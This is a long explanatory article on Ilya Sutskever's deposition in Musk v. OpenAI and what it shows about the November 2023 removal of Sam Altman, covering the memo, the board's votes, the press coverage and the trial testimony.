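# Ilya Sutskever's deposition in Musk v. OpenAI and what he said about removing Sam Altman

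## The firing, the lawsuit and the release of the transcript

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. On 1 October 2025 he gave a sworn deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Some of the questions concerned November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within a week. Parts of the transcript became public about a month later, and a claim has circulated since that Sutskever plotted the removal for over a year. TBPN Digest (2025) gives the starkest version, that he and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, did so together.

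Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", but that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible. He named Murati as the source of most of his evidence against Altman, but he did not describe a year-long scheme with her in the released excerpts.

### The board and the week of 17 November 2023

Altman was running Y Combinator, a startup incubator, when he, Sutskever, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI later added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. By November 2023 that board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board, worked at the company. The lawyers in the case call the other three the independent directors: Adam D'Angelo,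 head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. They needed one insider's vote for a majority to remove Altman, and Sutskever provided it.

The events ran as follows.

- Friday 17 November: the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as its chair. Brockman resigned from the company the same day, and Murati became interim chief executive.
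- The weekend of 18 and 19 November: executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. The directors also held brief talks about a merger with Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them. Sutskever signed the letter. By that morning, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported, he was saying in public that he "deeply regrets" his part.
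- The night of Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 November: OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

Sutskever told the jury in May 2026 that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). He had left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company. By autumn 2025 it had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*.

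### Musk's lawsuit

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and left in 2018. He first sued in February 2024. The case that produced the deposition began on 5 August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* lists it as case 4:24-cv-04722, and the press usually calls it Musk v. OpenAI. Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission he had paid for, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). By the time the case reached a jury, he was suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft for aiding and abetting them. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk wanted to slow down a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

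Altman's 2023 firing became part of the case through a ruling on discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence. In July 2025 a magistrate judge, who settles such disputes for the trial judge, ordered OpenAI to produce its documents on the firing. Eslinger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, reported that the magistrate judge agreed the documents were relevant to Musk's charitable trust and fraud claims. Evidence about the firing was also useful because much of the case depended on whom the jurors would believe. At trial, Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Sutskever, Murati and Toner to attack Altman's honesty.

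### Who asked the questions

A deposition is the questioning of a witness under oath before trial, with lawyers for each side present and a court reporter recording every word. No judge is present. A lawyer can object to a question by saying "object to form", which preserves the objection for later, and the witness normally answers anyway. The witness can decline to answer if his own lawyer instructs him to, and any dispute over that instruction goes to the court afterwards.

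Steven Molo questioned Sutskever for Musk, Sarah Eddy for OpenAI and Russell Cohen for Microsoft. Simona Agnolucci represented Sutskever and objected so often that Molo complained she had done nothing else all day. Sun (2025), in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, reported that the deposition lasted nearly ten hours. That figure probably includes breaks, since Agnolucci said on the record that she would not make her client available for more than seven hours, and the lawyers were still arguing after eight in the evening.

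Molo asked about the 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that Sutskever had sent to the independent directors, and got him to confirm that he had thought termination the right response. But most of the headlines came from his answers to Eddy, about the year he had spent considering Altman's removal, the "rushed" process and the Anthropic talks. Eddy represented a company that Altman ran, which had an interest in showing that the directors who dismissed Altman were hasty, out of touch or too close to a competitor. In line with that interest, she asked how often Toner and McCauley came to meetings in person, where they lived, and what ties Toner had to people connected with Anthropic. Agnolucci objected that this was a waste of time and irrelevant to the lawsuit. Eddy replied that the magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant.

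Sutskever's answers to Eddy may all be true, but she chose the topics and stopped when she had what she wanted. When Molo resumes questioning in the released excerpts, he asks about Sutskever's shares, new company and legal fees, and does not return to the year, the rush or Anthropic.

### How the transcript became public

The dispute that preceded publication began with two refusals at the deposition. Agnolucci instructed Sutskever not to say what his OpenAI shares were worth. Molo also learned that Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo, a critique of Brockman that Sutskever had also written and sent to the board. Molo declared the deposition unfinished. Agnolucci replied that Musk's team had known of the memo for some time and had never asked for it, and said she would not bring Sutskever back.

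Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson sided with Musk on 17 October, ordering Sutskever to hand over the memo and sit for a second deposition about his stake. Hixson reasoned that press reports had described the memo only as self-deleting, so until Sutskever testified, Musk's lawyers had no grounds to think a copy survived. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) quotes this reasoning but mistakenly names Brockman, the memo's subject, as its author.

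Sutskever then offered a narrowly limited video deposition and a look at the memo under strict confidentiality, which was less than the order required. Musk asked the court to begin contempt proceedings. On 29 October Hixson refused because his order had set no firm deadline. He gave Sutskever until 5 November to complete the deposition and produce the memo, unless the trial judge granted a stay. On 31 October the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the order, noting that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman, as MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) reported. According to Law360, she also told Sutskever to "exercise more restraint" because he was filing motions while the federal courts were working unpaid.

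The transcript was public by 2 November, the date of Sun's article. Some outlets wrote that all 365 pages had been released, while another described a 62-page document. The text circulating online has only 27 pages (128 to 132, 166 to 169, 300 to 312 and 349 to 353). The second excerpt ends just after Molo asks why the board agreed to reinstate Altman. The lawyers are closing the session on page 353, so the whole transcript could plausibly run to 365 pages, but that is weak evidence of how much of it was public. The 62-page document may have been a filing that contained the 27 pages along with cover sheets and other papers, though that is a guess.

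The discovery dispute helps explain the choice of pages. Pages 128 to 132 contain the exchange about copies of the Brockman memo, pages 166 to 169 the first refusal to value the shares, and pages 349 to 353 the second refusal and the closing argument over both. Eddy's examination, on pages 300 to 312, fits this explanation less well, though it includes her statement that the events of November 2023 were relevant to the case. A lawyer most likely chose these pages to win a motion about documents and shares. They make up less than one-twelfth of the 365-page transcript, so they are not Sutskever's full account of the removal.

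In January 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages of further evidence. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, says the pages include depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley, and describes these depositions as also partial.

### Sutskever's memory and interests

Sutskever testified nearly two years after the removal, and his memory was patchy, so his estimates of how long things took deserve some caution. He could not say when D'Angelo had asked him for the memo, or which directors had left the board before the removal became feasible. Asked whether he had resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said he did not remember but that it sounded "within the range".

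Sutskever also had money at stake. At the deposition he would say only that he still held an interest in OpenAI and that its value had risen since he left. According to evidence unsealed in January, his vested shares were worth $4 billion at the time of the firing. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified at the trial on 11 May 2026. Musk's lawyers argued that Sutskever could lose financially if Musk won. Sutskever answered that the order to disclose the figure invaded his constitutional right to financial privacy. He testified that on the Saturday after the firing he had not been concerned about losing his equity.

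Agnolucci first told Sutskever not to say who was paying his lawyers, then withdrew the instruction. Sutskever said he was not sure and had received no bills, but that it was probably OpenAI, "because I don't know who else it would be". He denied discussing the lawsuit or the deposition with anyone at the company, and he had not spoken to Altman for about ten months or a year.

These interests affect some parts of Sutskever's testimony more than others. He held billions of dollars in OpenAI shares, and OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, so he had good reason to go easy on Altman. Yet he confirmed under oath that in 2023 he had believed Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". That answer is more credible because it ran against his financial interest, although his new company competes with OpenAI, which gave him a smaller incentive to criticize Altman. His criticism of the board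 needs support from other witnesses before readers can rely on it much, because it helped the company whose lawyer was questioning him and spread the blame for a failed decision he had voted on.

### The verdict

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was two to three years, depending on the claim, and according to The American Bazaar, OpenAI's defence tried to show that any harm to Musk occurred before 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims (KTVU, *Live updates*; OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing and did not decide the allegations themselves.

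Musk called this "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The reports from May mention his plan to appeal but no filing. Even a successful appeal would be unlikely to settle whether the board was right to remove Altman, because the claims were about a charity's money and who had profited from it. The removal was only evidence in the case, and no court has ruled on whether it was justified.

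## Considering removal for at least a year, and reports of a long-planned ouster

The November 2025 reports of a long-planned ouster are based mainly on about a page of the transcript, near the end of Eddy's examination, where Sutskever answered a question about how long he had been considering the removal.

Eddy took her questions, and the phrases in them, from *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, an article by Keach Hagey that the Wall Street Journal published on 28 March 2025. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* describes the article as an excerpt from Hagey's book about Altman, which drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. Sutskever had told Molo earlier in the day that he was not familiar with the article. He told Eddy that he had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had.

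### Eddy's questions and his answers

Eddy read out a sentence in which Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for a moment when the "board dynamics" would allow Altman to be replaced as chief executive. Sutskever confirmed this. When she asked which dynamics he had been waiting for, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said this had come about through "a sequence of rapid departures from the board", but he could not remember who had left or why.

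Sutskever had so far accepted Hagey's account that he had been waiting for his chance. Eddy then asked how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. He answered "For some time," but then said "planning" was the wrong word "because it didn't seem feasible". When Eddy repeated the phrase, he said, "It was not feasible prior; so I was not planning." She then asked how long he had been considering it, and he said, "At least a year." Agnolucci objected, and Sutskever confirmed the figure when Eddy asked again.

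Sutskever's use of the word "prior" limits his denial to the time before the directors left. He did not deny making plans afterwards, and Eddy did not ask. He rejected the word "planning" on the ground that removal had not been feasible, which seems to assume that nobody can plan what cannot yet be done. But a person who wants an outcome, knows what stands in the way and waits for the obstacle to clear is arguably planning already. Sutskever's first response, before he had stopped to think about the word, was "for some time", so a sceptic can fairly give it some weight.

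"At least a year" is also imprecise, because it sets only a minimum. It could mean exactly one year or three. "Over a year", the phrase in several reports, rules out exactly one year, but that difference matters much less than what he was doing during that time. Eddy did not say what date to count back from either, but the natural reading is the removal itself, which would put the start no later than November 2022.

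### How many votes the removal needed

Outsiders can check at least part of his claim that removal was not feasible earlier, because the board's membership is public. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after the removal, reconstructs that membership from tax filings and archived web pages. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023. Six remained in November: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. The three who had left were Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas.

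Hoffman announced in March that he was stepping down because of conflicts with his investments, although Loeber notes that Hoffman's LinkedIn profile dates the departure to January. Zilis resigned on 23 March. Hurd entered the presidential race at the end of June, and on 13 July Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported that he was the third director to leave the board that year.

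Until October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, as reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). OpenAI's early bylaws, which the company filed with California's charity regulator in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), also let a majority remove a director without a meeting or prior notice to the others. The directors doubled as the corporation's "members", who could remove any director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent. Those bylaws capped the board at seven, so OpenAI must have amended them before the board grew to nine, and the 2023 text may have differed in other respects. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes the same basic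 rule, that directors could add or remove board members if a majority agreed.

The majority in November was Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. The table shows where those four would have stood at each stage of the year.

| Stage in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed | Directors outside the group of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 9 | 5 | Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd |
| After Hoffman left (January or March) | 8 | 5 | Altman, Brockman, Zilis, Hurd |
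| After Zilis left (23 March) | 7 | 4 | Altman, Brockman, Hurd |
| After Hurd left (by 13 July) | 6 | 4 | Altman, Brockman |

At the start of the year, the four were one vote short of a majority. Hoffman's exit left eight members, so they still needed five votes. After Zilis left, the board had seven members and four votes were enough. Hurd's exit didn't change the number needed, but Altman lost a possible defender.

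This fits what Sutskever said, provided that all five of the others were on Altman's side in January. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi counts five of the nine as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever, and calls the three who left Altman's allies. Zvi believes that Altman deserved to lose his job, so he is not neutral, but he had no obvious reason to inflate this number. Zilis is the doubtful case because she was an associate of Musk. If she was not "obviously friendly" with Altman, five of the nine directors met Sutskever's description in January, and the majority he said he was waiting for already existed.

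That would not make his answer false, because the test he described to Eddy is weak. A director can be on cool terms with a chief executive and still vote to keep him. Sutskever needed four or five directors willing to dismiss Altman, and the public record of the board's membership cannot show when he had them.

The dates also make it harder to believe that he had a plan ready. By Zvi's count, the condition was met in late March, but the board did not act until mid-November, nearly eight months later. Delay was risky because Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his removal, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), and one or two friendly appointments would have put the majority out of reach again.

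There is also no public evidence that Sutskever caused the departures. Semafor's sources said Altman asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it. Hurd left to run for president. Loeber found no stated reason for Zilis's resignation. He thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. On votes alone that is mistaken, because four votes would still have been enough with a seventh director. But Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the firing another way.

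Sutskever's attitude to Toner is also puzzling if he had long planned to remove Altman. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that "at least at one point" he expressed support for the idea. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint directors of his own. The board would have had five members, so Altman and Brockman would have needed one more vote, most likely Sutskever's. If Sutskever had spent a year working towards Altman's removal, he would probably not have wanted to lose one of his four votes and strengthen Altman. He may have been hiding his intentions, since he later kept the Altman memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to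 make them disappear", meaning the board's discussions. But on its face the episode suggests that he had not yet decided what to do.

### How the press retold the exchange

The Verge wrote that Sutskever had been waiting to propose the removal, which is fairly close to the transcript. He accepted the word "waiting", and "propose" came from Eddy's question. A reader could still mistakenly apply the year to the waiting, but Sutskever gave a length of time only for considering the removal.

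In *OpenAI*, a post about the deposition, Zvi wrote that Sutskever "had been looking to replace Altman for a year". That is a little stronger than saying he had been considering it, but Zvi printed the exchange directly below, so readers could see Sutskever reject the word "planning". Zvi also correctly explained that the departures made it possible to get enough votes to remove Altman.

Decrypt wrote that Sutskever "had been planning" the removal, using the verb he had withdrawn in the deposition, and compared it to a game of chess played with the board. The comparison overstates his role, since a chess player moves the pieces, and as far as anyone has shown, the directors who left did so for reasons unrelated to him. Telecomlive went further, writing that he had "been planning the coup against Sam Altman for over a year", which changes both the verb and the length of time. "Coup" is also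 an odd word for a vote that OpenAI's rules allowed.

Of the reported versions, the claim that Sutskever plotted with Murati differs most from this page of the transcript. Zvi quotes a social-media post saying that Sutskever "plotted over a year with Mira to remove Sam", and TBPN Digest gave a similar account. Murati's name does not come up in the exchange about the year. The post seems to combine two separate parts of the deposition, the year Sutskever spent considering removal and his statements that Murati had supplied most of the material for the memo.

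Other accounts dated the proposal itself to 2022. Sutskever was probably considering removing Altman by then, if "at least a year" is right. But he testified that removal was not feasible until directors started leaving, and those departures were all in 2023, so a proposal in 2022 would contradict his account.

### The trial testimony

Reports of Sutskever's court testimony in May 2026 are harder to assess because they disagree. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) opens with its headline's claim that he spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board. The next paragraph has a different claim, which Sutskever confirmed, that he had been considering action to remove Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 vote. The second claim matches the deposition and includes the date that Eddy left out.

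The headline claim does not match Sutskever's testimony. He told Molo that he first had discussions with the independent directors, and that D'Angelo, or the three of them together, then asked him to collect screenshots. Reuters itself reports that he prepared the document at the board's request. Some of the screenshots may already have been a year old, or a reporter may have combined his year of thinking with the document of evidence. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, repeated the phrase in its coverage of the trial. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) has a milder version, which leaves out removal and says only that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year.

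The reports also differ on Sutskever's discussions with Murati, which affects the case for a long-planned ouster. According to the Reuters story, Sutskever said he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". In another version of the Reuters copy, published by Republic World, they discussed Altman's behaviour "for a long time" before discussing his removal. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, also reports that long conversations about Altman's leadership came before talk of removing him. If the first version is right, two senior executives spent a long time discussing how to remove their boss. The other accounts suggest that they spent that time complaining about him, which is common in any company, and discussed removal later.

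None of the three includes the question he was answering, and the only words in quotation marks are "for a long time". The court reporter's transcript of that day would settle the matter. Until someone quotes it, the second reading seems somewhat more likely because it is more specific. An editor shortening a sentence can easily drop the word "after", but is much less likely to invent a separate stage of conversation. This is only a modest reason to prefer it. In both versions, he and Murati discussed removing Altman at some point.

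Murati's own evidence supports the part about complaints. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that, in recorded testimony the jury heard on 6 May, she said her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. The article says she accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg reports that she used those words about Musk. She may have said it of both men, but the discrepancy is another reason not to rely heavily on a short phrase from the trial coverage.

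### Whether it amounted to a plan

The case for calling the ouster long-planned is stronger than the careless headlines suggest. Sutskever had a motive. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's article, Altman had promised both Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research, and Sutskever started looking to replace Altman during the months of trouble that followed. Sutskever had also defined the circumstances in which removal would become possible, and he agreed under oath that he had been waiting for them. He discussed removal with Murati, who as chief technology officer knew as much about Altman's management as anyone. When the circumstances arrived, he secretly helped carry it out. Many people would call that a plan and attribute his objection to the word to caution in front of a lawyer.

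However, no one has identified any step Sutskever took toward removing Altman during most of that year. There is no sign that he proposed removal to any director in 2022 or early 2023, checked whether he had the votes or wrote anything down. His talks with the independent directors as a group probably took place in the last four months before the removal. He named D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as the people he was dealing with, and they were the only outside directors left after Hurd departed in July 2023, so earlier talks would have meant deliberately excluding Hurd. He wrote the memo later still, at their request.

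The directors' treatment of Murati is also evidence against a joint plot. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey, they were counting on her support, yet they did not tell her why they had fired Altman when they asked her to become interim chief executive. She may have known a good deal anyway, since Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, though he did not definitely remember doing so. But if the group had worked with her for a year to remove Altman, they would presumably have made sure she was ready to explain the firing.

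The released excerpts show no earlier steps, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the whole deposition were public, since whoever chose the excerpts probably had no reason to include Sutskever's account of how the idea developed. On the evidence so far, "considering" describes most of the year accurately, and "planning" fits only the final months, which his denial does not cover. Eddy referred to a conversation with Toner about Altman's management problems that Sutskever had already described, but the excerpts do not include that description. The missing passage could change this reading, because the date of the conversation would help show when Sutskever stopped considering removal and began to act on it.

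## The memo, the rushed process and the reaction of the staff

In sworn video testimony that jurors watched in May 2026, Toner said a starting point for the directors' talks with Sutskever was him reaching out to confide his concerns about Altman, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She gave no date in the reported testimony. Sutskever described the memo that followed as something the directors had asked him to prepare. That appears to be true, but it makes him sound more passive than he was, since on Toner's account he made the first move.

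### What Sutskever sent the directors

Sutskever had already discussed his complaints with the independent directors when someone, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) includes a CNN report that he spent months gathering evidence, which fits this sequence better than the one-year period given in the Reuters headline.

On the first page of the 52-page memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Molo asked whether he had wanted the directors to act on this. Sutskever said he had wanted them "to become aware of it", but that he thought action was appropriate. He answered "Termination" when Molo asked what action he meant.

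Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. He left Altman out because he expected Altman to stop the discussions. He used a disappearing email because he worried about a leak, but when Molo asked what exactly had worried him, he cited only "a generalized concern". At least one copy survived, and the lawyers used it at the deposition as Exhibit 19.

### Murati as the source

Sutskever said that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati. They included Murati's review of Altman and texts between Altman and Brockman. Eddy went through the memo section by section, asking Sutskever who had told him each thing and whether he had checked it.

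The memo's passage on Y Combinator looked weakest under questioning. Sutskever had written that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", and that he had created chaos there, started lots of new projects and set people against each other. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, now OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever did not check her account with Lightcap. The released excerpts do not show how Lightcap knew, if he did.

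Toner repeated the claim that Y Combinator had fired Altman in a podcast interview in May 2024. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, denied it and said Altman had instead faced a choice between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. Graham is an old ally of Altman's, so his denial does not settle the matter. But if Sutskever had called Lightcap or anyone senior at Y Combinator, he might have learned that the story was in dispute before he used it to help remove Altman. The memo also included a claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. That claim came from Murati too, and Sutskever did not ask Brockman about it.

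In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether they had done so, and he never raised it with them. He also did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati that he described. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati gave him.

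Sutskever has since come to see secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". This is a concession about his method, but he did not withdraw the memo's conclusion. When Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of one of the allegations, he said no.

Some of the memo was based on Sutskever's own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he considered lying. Another complaint, already years old by 2023, concerned Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms.

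### What other witnesses swore to

Murati's testimony supports one of the allegations Sutskever had not checked. He had written that Altman lied to her about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought the GPT-4 Turbo model needed to go before the deployment safety board. This internal group reviewed new models before release. At the deposition, Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it.

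Murati did know. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reported her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model could skip the safety board, and that this was not true. She had checked with Kwon, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the review. The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, which a questioner named when asking McCauley about the same claim.

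This is much better evidence than the memo, because Murati was describing her own conversations under oath. But it comes from the person who supplied the memo, and Altman could have misunderstood Kwon. McCauley also counted the episode among the board's reasons, but she said the directors had seen screenshots of it. Those were probably Murati's, so McCauley does not add a second witness. Musk's lawyers went further than Murati. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo's case included the claim that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which Murati's testimony contradicts.

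Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she replied, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against each other. She had also complained long before the memo. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was generating "chaos and churn".

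But Murati called her criticism "completely management related", and Khaleej Times reported that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Sutskever therefore used her material to argue for removing Altman, which by her own account she did not support.

The independent directors had reasons that did not depend on Murati. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, prints a passage from McCauley's deposition in which a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had played a part:

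- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had no safety board review
- his failure to tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT
- his false report that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board
- his statement that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review

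These were leading questions, and a "yes" does not show how much each incident mattered. Still, the directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, and McCauley knew what she had or had not said about Toner. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Altman made the remark about McCauley directly to Sutskever, so Sutskever was a direct witness too. Toner added that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund while he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director. Eddy's questions weakened the memo considerably, but they barely challenged this part of the case against Altman.

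Altman answered these accusations at trial. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", said he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings". Lopatto and Field (2026), also in *All of the updates*, reported his explanation about the fund, which was that he had held the position temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it. This explanation addresses the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but not the complaint that he should have told the directors.

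### Why the process was rushed

Eddy asked Sutskever whether he thought the process before the removal had been correct. "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed," he replied. He blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". At trial he repeated both criticisms and added that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED, which does not report what the advice was or who gave it.

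Sutskever's description of the board as "inexperienced" is only partly fair. McCauley had been a director since November 2018 and Toner since 2021. D'Angelo was not new to the board either, and he ran his own company. Sutskever more likely meant that they had never handled anything like the dismissal of a famous chief executive, which is plausible. He was also on the board, and he was as responsible as they were for failing to check his memo.

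Toner's testimony supports Sutskever's account of the process. She said that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, pulled either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer, according to Field and Lopatto. Murati said under oath that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to *All of the updates* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

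Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the best-known criticism of how the board handled the firing, telling the jury that it was "sort of amateur city, as far as I'm concerned". Unlike Sutskever, he was objecting to what happened after the firing. According to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, he asked the directors which incidents lay behind the phrase "not consistently candid" and got no details. He also had reason to be harsh, since Microsoft was a defendant and he had offered Altman a job that weekend.

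The directors' main reason for secrecy was the same as Sutskever's. In her 2024 interview, Toner said they were all sure that if Altman suspected their plans, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could act. Her deposition shows where that fear came from. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the board had already agreed that a director would have a conflict if involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then offered a different reason. Toner concluded that the two men were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active overseer. If D'Angelo had left then, the majority that later removed Altman would also have lacked its fourth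 vote.

The attempt to push out Toner came in October. By then, she said in the interview, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him", according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). In the testimony that reporters have quoted, neither Toner nor McCauley gives a specific reason for acting in mid-November. But directors who believed that Altman was trying to remove one of them had an obvious reason not to wait. McCauley's more general reason was that she doubted the board was really overseeing the company's for-profit arm, at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

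Sutskever spent a year making up his mind but seems to have spent very little of it preparing, which helps explain why the removal was hasty. The directors were also slow to decide. Toner said Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident, and it took years of these before the four stopped believing him. Once they had decided, they couldn't do much of the checking that a careful board would do, because word of any call to Lightcap, Yoon or Microsoft might have reached Altman.

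Inexperience seems a better explanation than secrecy for how badly the directors handled the announcement. The four of them signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November, according to Field, and announced the dismissal the next day. They could have drafted a fuller explanation beforehand without telling anyone. Altman testified that he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and called it "a terrible way to execute it". They told him it was too late to stop.

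### The staff's reaction and Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to cheer Altman's removal, but had not thought they would "feel strongly either way". Eddy had read him two sentences by Hagey, the source of the popular account, which said he "was astounded" by their response because he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer". He did not dispute that he had been astounded. Expecting indifference was less foolish than expecting cheers, but it was still a serious misjudgement. When Eddy asked why he had expected it, he said only, "That's what I thought."

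Sutskever was wrong about how the staff would react. On the morning of Monday 20 November, Hetzner and Ivanova counted more than 500 signatures on the employees' letter, from a staff they put at 700. Field gives the later total as more than 750, nearly everyone if the usual figure of about 770 employees is right. The signatories told the directors, "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. Sutskever signed the letter too, although he was still a director.

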